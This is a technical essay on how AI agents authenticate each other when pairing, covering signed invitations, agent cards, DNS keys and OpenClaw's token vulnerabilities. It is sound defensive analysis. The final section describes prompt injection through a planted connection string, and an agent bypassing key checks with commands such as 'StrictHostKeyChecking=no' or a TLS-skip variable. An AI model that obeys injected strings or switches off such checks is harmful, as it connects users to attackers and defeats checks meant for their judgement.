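An invitation is a connection string written as a structured message or link, and Alice's agent signs it with its private key. Bob's agent can check the signature without asking Alice or Bob, so a signed invitation looks easier than pairing codes or spoken digits, which need both of them to do something while their agents connect. What the signature proves depends on where Bob's agent gets the public key.

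### Checking a signature with the enclosed key

Suppose Alice's agent signs the address, fingerprint and token in her invitation, and encloses its public key so that Bob's agent can check the signature. Mallory intercepts the message, replaces the address, fingerprint and public key with her own, and signs the result with her private key. Bob's agent checks the signature against the public key in the message and finds it valid, because the holder of that key did sign the message.

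Checking the signature on a self-signed invitation still catches accidental damage before Bob's agent connects to anything. The check also fails if Mallory keeps Alice's key and changes only the address or the expiry date, because she can't sign with that key. She has to replace everything at once, but a program can do that as quickly as it can replace one field.

The signature proves more if Alice and Bob also compare fingerprints by phone. The call shows that the enclosed key is Alice's, and the signature then shows that the holder of that key wrote the rest of the invitation. Without a signature, the call would confirm the key but not the address or permissions in the invitation.

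*Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026), a draft for an internet protocol, requires the receiver to trace the signer's key to a trust anchor before using it to check any signature. Trujillo writes that "a signature that verifies under an untrusted key establishes nothing". This is right for an invitation that Bob's agent accepts immediately, but a little too strong for one whose key Bob will check later.

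The standard for signed web requests leaves it to each application to distribute the keys, as IETF's *Signature-Keys* (2026) explains. This draft proposes eight ways to do so and calls a key sent along with the request "pseudonymous". The key in a self-signed invitation is also pseudonymous, because Bob's agent can recognise the same signer next time but doesn't learn who the signer is.

### The invitation format in `wire`

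The published code of the messaging tool `wire` contains a self-signed invitation. According to wire's *pair_invite.rs*, Alice runs `wire invite`, which prints a link, and sends the link to Bob over any channel. Bob runs `wire accept` with the link. It starts with `wire://pair` and holds these fields in encoded form:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `v` | The version of the format, currently 1 |
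| `did` | Alice's identifier |
| `card` | Her agent card, with her public key and a signature of its own |
| `relay_url` and `slot_id` | The relay's address and her mailbox there |
| `slot_token` | A bearer token for posting to the mailbox |
| `nonce` | 32 random bytes that identify this invitation |
| `exp` | The time of expiry, by default 24 hours after she creates the link |

Alice's program writes the fields as JSON, a text format for structured data, and signs the resulting bytes with her private key. It then encodes the data and the signature in base64 and joins them with a full stop.

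Bob's program separates the two parts and checks the version and expiry time. It verifies the card's own signature, then uses the public key from the card to check the signature on the whole invitation. If every check passes, it pins the card with the label "VERIFIED" and saves the mailbox details. It then posts a signed reply to Alice's mailbox, containing Bob's card, his mailbox details and the nonce.

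Every key in these checks came from the link itself, so the label means that the link is intact and consistent. Nobody has yet confirmed that it came from Alice.

Alice's program likewise checks the reply with a key included in the reply. Only the nonce, which Alice sent to Bob, connects the reply with him. According to the comments in the code, possession of the nonce counts as Alice's consent, so the program pins the sender without asking her. No field names Bob as the recipient, and anyone who gets the link in time can accept the invitation. But if a stranger finds Alice in the public directory and writes without a nonce, the program pins nothing until she accepts the request.

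The project openly sums up this design as "pasting = trusting", since in its view the operator authenticates the invitation by carrying it from one channel to the other. The design is meant to pair two agents with a single paste and no configuration, and wire compares the link to a Discord invite, a Zoom link and a Signal group invitation. This version of the code keeps the older pairing codes and spoken digits as an option for operators who want stronger protection against a man-in-the-middle.

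The comparison holds for Alice, since all of these links admit anyone who has them. It works less well for Bob. Discord and Zoom links normally lead to the company's own domain, which Bob can read and which certificate authorities vouch for, but a `wire` link shows him only encoded text. If he followed a false Zoom link, he would probably notice that he was in a meeting with strangers. If he followed a false `wire` link, his agent would start exchanging messages with the false peer. The false group invitations that Black describes also make the Signal comparison less reassuring.

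### Invitations in Aries and DIDComm

Developers of digital identity software were designing invitations years before language-model agents needed them. Aries is a family of specifications for programs that hold and exchange credentials, such as a digital diploma. These programs are called agents, but they don't involve a language model. They communicate through a protocol called DIDComm and identify each other by decentralised identifiers (DIDs). A program can look up a DID to find the owner's keys and addresses. Some DIDs contain the key, while others refer to a public ledger.

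West, Bluhm and colleagues (2018), in *0160*, defined an unsigned invitation that contains a suggested name and either a DID, or a key and an address. When Bob's agent answers Alice's invitation, Alice's agent sends a signed response containing the keys it will use from now on. Bob's agent must check that signature against the key in the invitation "for continuity". The check shows that the response comes from whoever wrote the invitation, so if an attacker replaced the invitation, the attacker's response passes. West and colleagues say that the finished connection has no trust associated with it, and that the two sides should next exchange proofs, such as credentials.

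The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Aries RFC 0434* defines the later invitation format, which is now recommended. An invitation can state a name and a purpose, such as issuing a graduate's credential from "Faber College", but the specification describes both as self-attested. The invitation is plain text and has no field for a signature.

If an invitation contains a DID that Bob's agent is already connected to, the agent can reply over the existing encrypted connection. A forged invitation that reuses the real college's DID then only leads Bob back to the real college. Mallory can still write "Faber College" beside a new DID of her own, and Bob's agent would treat that as a new connection.

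A DIDComm v2 invitation must include the sender's DID. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIDComm Messaging v2.x Editor's Draft* forbids putting private information in the invitation, because other people may see the link or QR code. A mailbox token like the one in `wire` would break that rule. The invitation is again plain text, though a DIDComm-based protocol documented in the IOTA Wiki lets the sender sign it to protect against tampering. Bob still has to know that the DID in a signed invitation is Alice's.

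*Aries RFC 0066* (Den Hartog, 2019) proposes wrapping the older Aries invitation in a signature whose header names the signing key. Its status is still "proposed". The result would be another self-signed invitation. In the worked example, the signing key differs from the key that the invitation asks the receiver to use, and nothing in the example connects the two.

Den Hartog advises against signing messages by default, because the receiver can show a signature to others as proof of who wrote the message. That is a real drawback in a private conversation but a small one for an invitation, which contains little that Alice would want to deny. The documentation of *didcomm 0.4.1*, a software library, lists an unknown recipient as one of the few cases in which a signature is necessary, and many invitations have an unknown recipient.

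### Signed agent cards

In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an agent fetches another agent's card from a fixed path on a website to learn where to send tasks and how to log in. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes an attack that the security company Palo Alto Networks calls shadowing. The attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that tasks meant for the trusted agent go to the attacker.

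Version 0.3 of the protocol added signatures to cards in July 2025, and version 1.0 specified exactly how to create and check them. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, signing remains optional and clients should verify signatures when present, but the client's operator still has to decide which signers to accept.

Each signature comes with a short header that names the signing key and may include a web address, called `jku`, from which the client can download the key. A client that follows any `jku` it receives is no safer than one that uses an enclosed key, because Mallory can sign the copied card herself and give an address on her own site. The client first has to know which keys, or which key addresses, belong to Alice.

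AG2 is a framework for building agents. Its documentation, *Card Signing*, says that the signature ties the card to "a key the client already trusts". The developer supplies the function that finds this key and a list of acceptable signature algorithms. Once the developer turns verification on, AG2 refuses any unsigned card, including one from a registry or a file on disk. Otherwise, an attacker could get past the check by deleting the signature.

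By default, neither AG2 nor the library *zeph-a2a 0.22.1* verifies the signature on a card. An operator can change this in the settings of either program. The zeph-a2a library is stricter about where keys may come from. It uses only keys that the operator has stored beforehand and never downloads one from the card's `jku`.

Ghumare separates the integrity of a card from the identity of its owner. After verifying the signature, the client still has to decide whether to give work to the organisation behind the key. A valid signature also doesn't make the card's text safe. Descriptions and example prompts from the card can be passed to the client's language model, and a malicious agent can sign a card that contains hidden instructions.

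### An earlier key or a mutual contact

Bob's agent can check a signed invitation most directly against a key it has already pinned. If Alice moves her agent to another machine but keeps the key, Bob's agent can check the new invitation without consulting anyone. To forge it, Mallory needs Alice's private key. But if Mallory intercepted the first contact and substituted her own key, Bob's agent pinned that key, and every invitation she later signs with it will pass.

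When Alice invites Bob without any earlier contact, a third person can vouch for her key. Suppose Bob's agent pinned Carol's key when Bob and Carol met, and Carol knows Alice. Carol can sign a short statement that gives Alice's name and public key. Bob's agent checks the statement with Carol's key, then uses the key in the statement to check Alice's invitation. Neither Alice nor Bob needs a domain or a certificate authority, so this would suit people who run agents at home.

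Bob then depends on Carol. She can vouch for the wrong key, deliberately or not, and so can anyone who steals her private key. If she copied what she thought was Alice's key from the same chat that Mallory controls, she has put a genuine signature on Mallory's key, so Bob should ask how she got the key.

### Web domains and DNS records

Bob may know Alice's web domain without having seen her key. The agent software Bernstein bases trust on the domain and serves an agent's card and the keys for checking it from the same site. When a client downloads both over an encrypted connection, the signature adds little, because the site's web certificate already authenticates everything the site sends. The signature is more useful once somebody has copied the card to a cache or registry. According to AG2, the signature stays with the card, whereas the certificate protects only the connection.

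Anyone who breaks into Alice's web server can replace the card and the keys together. So can anyone who takes over her account at her domain registrar, since control of the domain is enough to get a new certificate. An attacker can also use a lookalike domain, as with OpenClaw's join URLs, so Bob has to know the right domain from somewhere other than the invitation.

Alice can put the key in DNS instead, much as administrators do with SSH fingerprints. Nemethi (2026), in *Agent Identity and Discovery (AID)*, a draft from March that was due to expire in September, proposes a text record at a fixed name such as `_agent.example.com`. The record gives the agent's address and protocol, and can include a public key. If it does, the client follows these steps:

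1. It sends 32 random bytes to the address in the record.
2. The server returns a signature with the time at which it signed.
3. The client rejects the signature if that time differs from its own clock by more than five minutes.
4. It checks the signature with the public key from the record.

The exchange proves that the server at the listed address holds the listed key. But the address and the key came from the same record, so Mallory can replace both, just as she can in a self-signed invitation. If she runs the network in Bob's café, she can forge the DNS answer, as she can with SSH fingerprints in DNS. Her server then passes the test, and its web certificate is valid because the address is on her own domain.

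DNSSEC would expose the forged answer, but Nemethi makes it optional. Under the "balanced" preset, a client that can't validate the answer should warn the user and continue. The client checks a key only if the record has one, so Mallory could also leave the key out. The "strict" preset requires both a key and DNSSEC, which closes the gap but would exclude many domains if agents' domains resemble those in Neef and Wisiol's scan. In that scan, fewer than half of the domains with a correct SSH fingerprint had DNSSEC.

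Even a strict client can't detect a false record published through Alice's own DNS account, because the DNS provider signs it like any other record. Nemethi places compromised DNS servers outside the scope of the protocol.

### Certificate authorities and registries

An organisation can vouch for its agents by running a certificate authority, as it might for its SSH servers. Trujillo describes this for organisations that let each other start agents. The organisation that owns an approved agent template issues a signed grant, much like an invitation. The grant names both organisations and the template, lists the permissions, sets a lifetime and limits how many agents may run at once.

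The receiver must already hold an anchor for the issuer's certificate authority. Trujillo offers three ways to arrange this. Both organisations can trust a shared root authority, one can explicitly accept the other's authority, or both can use a public one. If the receiver has no anchor that covers the signers, it must refuse the grant, even if the signatures are valid.

Each grant needs two signatures made with different keys, one from the template's owner and one from a policy authority that approves changes. A thief with only one key can't issue a grant. But the same certificate authority may have certified both signers, so someone who controls that authority could create two false signers. The draft is also largely untried outside the work of its author, Trujillo, who maintains all three existing implementations.

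A registry, which lists agents and their keys, could serve people who have no such authority. Bob would then rely on the registry's operator to give him Alice's key and to stop Mallory from taking over Alice's account or registering under her name first. A registry that only stores self-signed cards isn't an anchor, because anyone can submit such a card. Ghumare notes that A2A has no standard registry, so each agent's operator has to choose which one to trust.

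### Owner approval of the first key

Agoragentic, a marketplace for agents, doesn't approve a new partner on a valid signature alone. Its *Prepare an owner-reviewed A2A federation proposal* asks the partner to publish a card on its own website with a key that it uses for nothing else. The partner then signs a reply to Agoragentic's invitation, which creates only pending evidence. Agoragentic fetches the card again, and a human owner compares the site, the card's hash, the key, the declared consent and the contacts before pinning anything.

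The partner receives a single-use challenge to sign only after that. A correct answer shows that the partner controls the pinned key. Agoragentic expressly does not treat a correct answer as proof of legal identity, and it does not give the partner permission to receive payments or run tools.

This rule prevents the mistake of treating a self-signed reply as an introduction. An anchor is still needed, because the card and the key both come from the partner's site. If Mallory proposed a partnership from a convincing domain of her own, all the technical evidence would be consistent. The owner would have to learn from a contact known from elsewhere that the real partner uses a different domain.

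### What the signature should cover

Even a signature from a trusted key protects only what it covers. An invitation's signature should include at least these fields:

| Field | What Mallory can do if the signature omits it |
|---|---|
| The public key to pin | Substitute her own key beside a valid signature from whoever vouches for Alice |
| The address | Redirect Bob's agent to her machine |
| The intended recipient | Use an invitation that Alice made for somebody else |
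| The permissions | Turn read-only access into permission to run commands |
| The expiry time | Revive an old invitation |
| The nonce | Pass off copies of one invitation as several different ones |

The signature in `wire` covers the key, address, expiry time and nonce. The format has no fields for a recipient or permissions, which Trujillo's grants do have. Agoragentic's challenge ties the partner's answer to hashes of both agents' cards and addresses, and to terms such as a ban on delegating work to other agents.

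To see why the recipient matters, suppose Alice's gateway invites Carol's agent, with permission to run commands. The gateway signs the address, permissions, expiry time and nonce, but the invitation also contains the fingerprint of Carol's key, which is not signed. Mallory, who can read the chat, copies the invitation, replaces Carol's fingerprint with her own and presents the altered copy to the gateway before Carol presents the original.

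The gateway checks the invitation's signature with its own key and finds it valid. The invitation is unexpired and unused, and Mallory can prove that she holds the key whose fingerprint it now contains, so the gateway admits her with Carol's permissions. If the signature had covered the fingerprint, Mallory's change to the fingerprint would have invalidated the signature.

Trujillo warns of the same attack on policies, the signed documents that set what an agent may do. If the signature doesn't cover the agent's identifier, an attacker can present one agent's policy for another. If the version number is unsigned, someone who has kept an old policy with wider permissions can raise its number above the current one without invalidating either of its two signatures.

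Alice can name a recipient's key in an invitation only if she already knows it, and at first contact she often doesn't. In that case, only the secrecy of the invitation's token or nonce keeps other people out.

The two sides also have to agree on the exact bytes that the signature covers. Reordering the fields in JSON data or adding spaces doesn't change the data, but it makes a genuine signature fail. Common Agent Runtime's *car-a2a 0.6.0* mentions that common tools in the programming languages Rust and Python order the fields differently. `wire` avoids the problem by sending the signed bytes themselves, which Bob's program checks exactly as they arrived. A2A 1.0 and Trujillo's draft instead use the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a set of rules that lets each side rebuild identical bytes from the data. These rules are easy to neglect, and one of Trujillo's own three implementations doesn't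 conform to the draft because it uses a programming language's ordinary JSON output.

Rebuilding the bytes creates another vulnerability if a field appears twice. Suppose Alice gives Mallory a genuine invitation with read-only access, and Mallory inserts a second permissions field ahead of the original, this one allowing commands. The part of Alice's gateway that checks signatures keeps only the last permissions field, so it rebuilds the original bytes and finds a valid signature. If the part that assigns permissions reads the message separately and keeps the first field, Mallory can run commands. Trujillo therefore requires receivers to detect duplicate fields and refuse the whole document.

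## Tokens that expire and work once

When Alice's invitation doesn't name Bob's key, her agent can recognise him only by the handoff token, and it admits whoever presents that token first. The risk depends largely on how long the token works, how many times it can be used, and what it allows.

### What a valid token proves

A handoff token gives evidence only to the side that issued it. Alice's agent generated the secret and put it in the connection string, so a newcomer who presents it must have received the string from Alice or from somebody who copied it. When Bob connects with the token, he learns nothing about Alice, because he can't test it and a false gateway can accept any token.

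Expiry and single use restrict what Mallory can do with a stolen string, but they don't stop her from altering a string before Bob uses it. Bob then connects to her machine instead of Alice's, and her machine can ignore the expiry time. She can also enrol with Alice in Bob's place while the genuine token still has nearly all its lifetime left.

Software can also send its token to the wrong machine. According to GitLab's *GHSA-r2c6-8jc8-g32w* (2026), versions of OpenClaw before 2026.1.29 took a gateway's address from a link, connected to it without asking the user and sent a token. Mallory only had to get someone to open a link that contained her own machine's address. Even a token that lasted only a few minutes would have reached her before it expired.

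### From join code to device token

OpenClaw's join code is the random part of a join URL. A new machine exchanges it for a handoff token, which OpenClaw calls a bootstrap token, and then exchanges that for a credential of its own. The procedure in OpenClaw's documentation has four steps:

1. Alice runs `openclaw devices join-code` on her gateway, which requires administrative credentials. The gateway creates a code with 128 random bits and prints the URL and a command for Bob to paste.
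2. Bob pastes the command on the new machine, and his program fetches the URL. The gateway returns the setup data, including the handoff token, and will not do so again for that code.
3. The program connects to the gateway and presents the token together with its public key.
4. The gateway accepts the token and issues a lasting device token, which the program saves for later connections.

The code and the handoff token expire together after about ten minutes. If Bob wants to run the program as a background service, the program makes its first connection before installing the service. The service's command and settings therefore never contain the handoff token, and the service can restart long after the token has expired.

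The ten-minute limit applies only to enrolment. A machine that enrols in the ninth minute keeps its access until somebody removes it from the gateway, so Mallory only needs to enrol once within that time.

A gateway gives the same reply for a used code as for one that never existed, so someone who tries codes from an old log can't tell which were genuine. Bob also can't tell why his own code failed.

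### Guessing and leaks

Join codes are too hard to guess even without the ten-minute limit, so preventing guessing is not the limit's purpose. There are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible codes. Suppose Mallory could send a billion guesses per second, far more than a home gateway could answer. In ten minutes she would make 6 × 10^11 guesses and have about a 1 in 6 × 10^26 chance of finding a particular code. If the code never expired and she guessed for a century, her chance would still be only about 1 in 10^20.

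With a six-digit code, the time limit would matter a lot. At a hundred guesses per second, Mallory would have a 6 per cent chance of guessing the code in ten minutes, and she could try all million codes in under three hours. A PAKE avoids this by allowing only one guess.

Expiry helps against copies found later in chat histories, logs and screenshots. Suppose Mallory first sees a string at a random moment in the 30 days after Alice sent it. The table shows the chance that its secret still works.

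| Secret in the string | Bob uses it after two minutes | Nobody uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Works once, expires after ten minutes | 1 in 21,600 | 1 in 4,320 |
| Works once, expires after 24 hours | 1 in 21,600 | 1 in 30 |
| Permanent and reusable | Certain | Certain |

If Bob uses the string quickly, single use provides nearly all the protection, and it makes no difference whether the string expires after ten minutes or 24 hours. The time limit matters when he is slow, or when he gives up and Alice sends a new string while the old one is still unused in the chat. Neither limit helps much against a program that monitors the chat, because it reads the string within a second.

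OpenClaw also limits copies of the secret. When a user requests a pairing QR code in the browser interface, OpenClaw doesn't save the secret in the chat transcript or the browser's disk cache, and reloading the page discards the code. A setup code that its bot sent through Telegram may remain in the chat history, but it expires after ten minutes.

### The 24-hour invitations in `wire`

Invitations in the messaging tool `wire` last 24 hours by default, while an OpenClaw join code lasts 10 minutes. This is probably because an OpenClaw owner often copies a command between two machines within reach, whereas a `wire` user sends a link to another person, who may not see it right away.

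In wire's published code (*pair_invite.rs*), however, each invitation link contains the same lasting token that Alice's own program stores for her mailbox, and that token doesn't expire with the invitation. Someone who finds the link a month later can apparently still post to her mailbox, and can also read it if the relay uses one token for both posting and reading, as slancha-wire's threat model describes.

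Alice's program has a second gap in how it handles the nonce, which is supposed to make an invitation work once. The program keeps a record of each invitation and deletes that record after the last permitted use, or when a reply arrives too late. A reply whose nonce has no record should fail. But by default `wire` also lets strangers who found Alice in the public directory send requests, and while that setting is on, the program doesn't reject an unknown nonce. It pins the sender just because the reply contains a nonce.

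In the current code, a used link would work again, and an expired one would work on the second attempt. Alice can prevent this by setting `accept_unknown_pair_drops` to false, but the link would still contain the mailbox token, which should not be there.

### Four faults in OpenClaw's setup codes

OpenClaw had a similar problem until March 2026, and it took several attempts to fix. The advisories show that a short-lived token can still be reusable, have permissions that aren't fixed, or not be tied to the newcomer's key.

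The first fault was that setup codes contained the gateway's permanent secret. According to *GHSA-7h7g-x2px-94hj* (2026), an entry in OSV's database of flaws in open-source software, both `/pair` and `openclaw qr` put the shared gateway token or password directly into the code. Anyone who found an old code could decode it and use the secret until the owner changed the secret.

OpenClaw version 2026.3.12 replaced the permanent secret with a short-lived token that is valid only for enrolment. Installing the new version doesn't protect a gateway whose old codes have already leaked, because the secret in them still works. OpenClaw therefore told owners to change the shared credential if their codes might have leaked.

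The new tokens expired, but a device could present one more than once. Corgea's *OpenClaw bootstrap setup codes could be replayed to escalate pending pairing scopes* describes the resulting attack, which other databases list as CVE-2026-32987. Suppose Alice intends to give a device read access:

1. The device presents the token and asks for `operator.read`, the permission to read from the gateway. The gateway creates a request and waits for Alice's approval.
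2. The device presents the same token again and asks for `operator.admin`, which gives administrative access.
3. The gateway adds the wider permission to the waiting request.
4. Alice approves the request, and the device becomes an administrator.

The code change in OpenClaw's *fix(auth): make device bootstrap tokens single-use to prevent scope escalation* shows that the gateway had already tied the token to the key of the first device to present it, so a different device with a copy would have failed. The check didn't help because the attack came from that first device, and the gateway merged each new set of permissions with the previous one.

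In version 2026.3.13, the gateway deletes the token as soon as a device successfully presents it. The new test repeats the attack, and the second attempt fails, so the device ends up with only `operator.read`. OSV's *CVE-2026-32987* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10, while GitLab's *GHSA-63f5-hhc7-cx6p* (2026) gives 8.1. The scores use different versions of the scoring system, and GitLab's also reflects the attack's need for user participation, presumably the approval.

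A device could still request too much access the first time it used a token. GitLab's *GHSA-gg9v-mgcp-v6m7* (2026), from 3 April, reports that OpenClaw hadn't tied setup codes to the role and permissions the owner intended. If Alice created a code for a device that should only carry out commands, the device could use it to request control of the gateway. OSV's *CVE-2026-41386* (2026) also notes that the attack worked on first use, so making the token single-use had not prevented it.

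Since version 2026.3.22, the gateway has stored the permitted roles and permissions with the token. Tests in OpenClaw's code by April cover several ways of exceeding them (OpenClaw, 2026). The gateway refuses a device that asks for `operator.admin` if the token doesn't include it, and a device that registers as a node but asks for an operator's read permission. A device may ask for less than the token allows. A refused request leaves the token valid, so Alice doesn't have to issue a new one after a mistake.

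The same tests show that OpenClaw had by then relaxed the single-use rule to let one device use a token twice. A phone takes two roles, node and operator, and presents the token once for each. After the first use, the gateway ties the token to that device's key, as before, and rejects any other device. It counts the token as fully redeemed only after the second use.

The fourth fault looks much like the second. According to GCVE's *GHSA-9V8J-9C9G-W66C* (2026), someone with access to a token whose pairing request was still pending could present it again and ask for broader permissions. The published description doesn't give the cause, but the relaxed rule may well have let the problem back in. The consequences were apparently smaller this time, perhaps because the limits stored with the token still applied. GitHub rated the flaw low severity, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-53862* (2026) gives it 4.2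 out of 10.

Version 2026.5.12 fixed it. Owners who couldn't update yet were told to keep pairing codes secret and cancel any pending request they didn't expect. OpenClaw's release notes for a test version of 2026.5.12 also list a new requirement that someone approve devices that pair with a setup code.

These limits don't help if the wrong person can create a token. Before version 2026.5.4, anyone Alice allowed to send commands to her agent in a chat, including a guest in a shared chat, could type `/pair` and get a valid setup code from the gateway, even without permission to manage devices. GitLab's *GHSA-xr4f-mjxj-w6w5* (2026) rates the severity of this flaw at 8.3.

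### The race to present the token

Even a token with all four properties works for whoever presents it first. If Mallory reads the chat as messages arrive, her program can enrol within a second, while Bob is still switching windows. The gateway then ties the token to her key and rejects Bob's. This is trust on first use again, but now the gateway accepts an unproven key from the newcomer.

Bob at least gets an error. Warner relied on this when he proposed his invitation codes, expecting the person who was locked out to complain. A join code's error is less informative, because a stolen code produces the same message as an expired or mistyped one. OpenClaw advises creating a new code. If Alice does only that, Bob enrols normally with the second code and Mallory's device stays on the gateway. Alice should first check whether a device has enrolled since she sent the first code.

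Approval by the owner can stop Mallory, but OpenClaw often skips it. According to OpenClaw's current documentation for `openclaw qr`, its official phone apps connect automatically when the metadata in their setup code matches, while other requests wait for review. A node that joins with an administrator's setup link also connects automatically. In both cases, nobody looks at the newcomer's key before the newcomer gains access.

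What Mallory wins depends on the permissions in the token. Older OpenClaw pages describe a default without administrative access, and the tests from April match them. The current default for phones on an encrypted connection includes it:

| Setup code | Permissions of the operator token |
|---|---|
| Default, encrypted connection | `operator.admin`, `operator.approvals`, `operator.read`, `operator.talk.secrets`, `operator.write` |
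| With `--limited`, or on an unencrypted local network | The same without `operator.admin` |
| With `--voice-node` | `operator.read`, `operator.talk` |

On an unencrypted local network, Mallory can copy the token from the traffic without seeing the chat. She then has to get it to the gateway before Bob does, for example by delaying his traffic. OpenClaw can't prevent this race without encryption, so it leaves out administrative access. For phones, it also refuses unencrypted gateway addresses on the public internet or on Tailscale.

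The remaining permissions are still considerable, since `operator.write` lets a device do more than read. A voice device doesn't have that permission, so it can't send messages or change the gateway's configuration. An owner who wants full access has to set up encryption and create a new code. `--voice-node` is the better choice for a kitchen speaker on any network, because a thief would get very little.

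A gateway can also settle the race by checking the new machine's identity over SSH, as OpenClaw does when the owner can already log in to that machine. When the machine asks to join as a node, the gateway connects back to it over SSH, accepting only a host key it already knows. The gateway runs a command that prints the machine's device identifier and public key, and approves the machine only if both exactly match those in the request. Mallory's request fails because the key on the owner's machine isn't hers. This works without a token, but Alice rarely has SSH access to Bob's machine.

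Bob could instead send Alice his key's fingerprint before she creates the token, so that her gateway accepts the token only with that key. Mallory could then read the token but not use it. But if Mallory can alter messages, she can replace Bob's fingerprint with her own, and Alice will issue the token to her.

### Tokens tied to a key

After enrolment, the gateway knows the device's public key, so it can require the device to sign something with its private key each time it uses a token. This is called proof of possession. A thief who copies the token from a log, a backup or network traffic can't use it without the private key.

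DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession", is an extension of OAuth that does this for web requests. The client proves that it holds a private key when it asks for a token, and the issuer ties the token to a hash of the matching public key. With each request, the client also sends a short signed statement containing the web address, the type of request, the time, a random identifier and a hash of the token. The server checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the one tied to the token.

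OpenClaw's equivalent is the random value that a device signs each time it connects. According to OpenClaw's description of its gateway protocol, the gateway issues each device token for one device and one role, and the device's identifier comes from the fingerprint of its key. A stolen device token should therefore be useless with another key, although a few trusted paths let programs connect without a device key.

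DPoP helps protect against a relay. If Bob's client connects to Mallory's address, the client's signed statement contains that address, so Alice's server rejects the statement when Mallory relays it. OpenClaw's signature apparently lacks this protection because it doesn't name the gateway.

The proof doesn't show who is entitled to enrol. If Mallory races Bob for the handoff token, she can sign with her own key, and her signature will be valid. The proof also doesn't stop malware on Bob's machine, which may be able to copy his private key or use it there.

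Having a key shouldn't by itself grant permission to do anything, either. OSV's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j* describes a flaw in OpenClaw versions 2026.2.22 to 2026.2.24 that let anyone with the shared gateway secret attach a new, unapproved device key and claim `operator.admin`. Those versions also still put the shared secret in setup codes, so an old code from a chat could have been enough to take over the gateway. The planned fix was to require such a device to pair before connecting as an operator.

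### Failed pairings, wrong clocks and unattended machines

Strict limits cause more failed pairings. If Bob's connection drops after the gateway has deleted the token but before he receives the lasting one, he needs a new code. In OpenClaw's tests from April, the gateway avoids this by restoring the token's record after a failed send. The record contains the device's key, so the restored token should work only for the device that first presented it.

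Join URLs can also fail when sent over chat, because many chat services open links to create a preview. The gateway responds to each code only once, so the preview request could use up the code before Bob runs the command, and the chat service would receive the setup data. Sending the code as plain text, without a web address, avoids the preview.

In `wire`, the program of Bob, the newcomer, checks the invitation's expiry time against his own clock, so the clock's accuracy can matter. With a lifetime of 24 hours, an error of a few minutes rarely does. If the invitation lasted only ten minutes, a clock running eleven minutes fast would make Bob's program reject a new one. A slow clock does less harm, because Alice's program checks the time again when it receives the reply.

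That second check can leave a pairing half finished. Suppose Bob accepts the invitation after 23 hours and Alice's laptop is closed until the next morning. By then the invitation has expired, so her program ignores the reply, although Bob's program has already pinned her key. Using the time the relay received Bob's reply would be fairer, but Alice would have to trust the relay's clock.

OpenClaw mostly avoids the problem by using the gateway's clock. The gateway records when it issued a token and checks whether the token has expired. A device must also sign a timestamp when it connects, but it signs the one the gateway has just sent, so it can still connect if its own clock has reset.

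Unattended machines are harder to pair because nobody is there to paste a second code. When a setup-code pairing has to wait for approval, OpenClaw tells the device to keep trying with the same token. A headless node waits at most 30 seconds between attempts, but the token still expires ten minutes after its creation. If the owner hasn't approved the pairing by then, somebody has to start again. The device couldn't keep retrying if the token worked only once, which is another reason to tie the token to the device's key and permissions instead of counting how often the device presents it.

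Temporary machines, such as containers that exist for a single job, often create a new key pair each time they start. The gateway treats each one as a new device, which needs a new token unless the gateway approves it some other way. A program therefore has to create the tokens. On cloud machines it sets up itself, OpenClaw keeps the enrolment credentials away from the node process it launches, so code running in that process doesn't inherit them.

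The program that creates the tokens needs a lasting credential, which for join codes must give administrative access to the gateway. If Mallory steals this credential, she can issue herself a new ten-minute token whenever she likes. An owner should keep it on the gateway or a similarly protected machine, and never copy it to the temporary machines.

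## Who performs the check when an agent makes the connection

Bob can paste Alice's connection string into a terminal himself or ask his agent to make the connection. If he asks his agent, a language model finds the string, runs the command and reads any warning or question that appears. Bob may then never see the safeguards that depend on his judgement.

### Strings from pages and messages

When Bob pastes the string himself, he knows which chat it came from. A model receives Bob's request, Alice's message, web pages and the output of its tools as one long text, and it may follow instructions an attacker placed there, which is called prompt injection. The *Execution (AML.TA0005)* section of OpenClaw's threat model lists chat messages with adversarial instructions as one route for such attacks.

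Mallory can therefore attack without altering Alice's string or having access to the chat or the network. Suppose Bob tells his agent to follow the connection instructions on Alice's project page, where Mallory has posted a comment with her own string and the words "new address, use this one". If the model picks that string, Bob's agent connects to Mallory's machine and finds that her key matches the fingerprint in that string.

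The messaging tool `wire` makes this mistake possible. Its server offers models a tool, `wire_invite_accept`, that takes only an invitation link. According to Slancha's *mcp.rs*, the tool pins the issuer's key from the link and creates an identity and a mailbox for Bob if he has none. Wire's "pasting = trusting" rule assumes that an operator moved the link, which isn't true if a model took it from a web page.

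### Strings that a model copies wrongly

A model copies a string by generating it again piece by piece, so unlike a clipboard, it can drop or change a character. If it gets one character in 10,000 wrong, it will spoil a 64-character fingerprint about once in 160 attempts and a 400-character setup code about once in 25.

Most of these errors only make the connection fail. An error in the domain of an OpenClaw join URL is more dangerous, because it can lead Bob's machine to a lookalike domain that Mallory has registered.

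It would also be a mistake to ask a model whether two fingerprints match. A few lines of ordinary code can compare every character, and persuasive text can't change the result.

The model doesn't have to handle the string if a program can read it from a file. ConnectOnion, which makes software for running agents, added this option after a test needed a new invite code for a single run. The testers could have put the code in a permanent settings file or in the environment, a set of values that the coding agent and its tools inherit. ConnectOnion's *An Invite Is Not an Environment* describes how the program instead reads the code from a file and holds it only in memory, which keeps the code out of the command history and away from the model.

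ConnectOnion's developers wanted to keep the invite code secret, but their method also prevents copying errors. While making the change, they found that the program had been logging every invite code, accepted or rejected. A token that passes through a model is similarly exposed, since it stays in the record of the conversation.

### Checks that an agent can switch off

When a key doesn't match, Bob may stop and ask Alice why. A model told to get the connection working may instead treat the error as an obstacle, and a workaround is usually available. With SSH, it can delete the old key from `known_hosts` or run the command with `StrictHostKeyChecking=no`, which overrides a stricter setting in the user's configuration file.

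In `wire`, the environment variable `WIRE_INSECURE_SKIP_TLS_VERIFY` turns off certificate checks for all of the program's web connections. slancha-wire intends it for company networks where antivirus software replaces every certificate. The program prints a red warning the first time it sends something, but if an agent ran the command, the warning goes to the agent and Bob may never see it.

The project points out that message signatures still work in this mode. That helps with peers whose keys Bob's agent has already pinned. But at first contact, `wire` downloads the other agent's card over the same unchecked connection. Mallory can replace the card with one she has signed herself, and all her later signatures will be valid.

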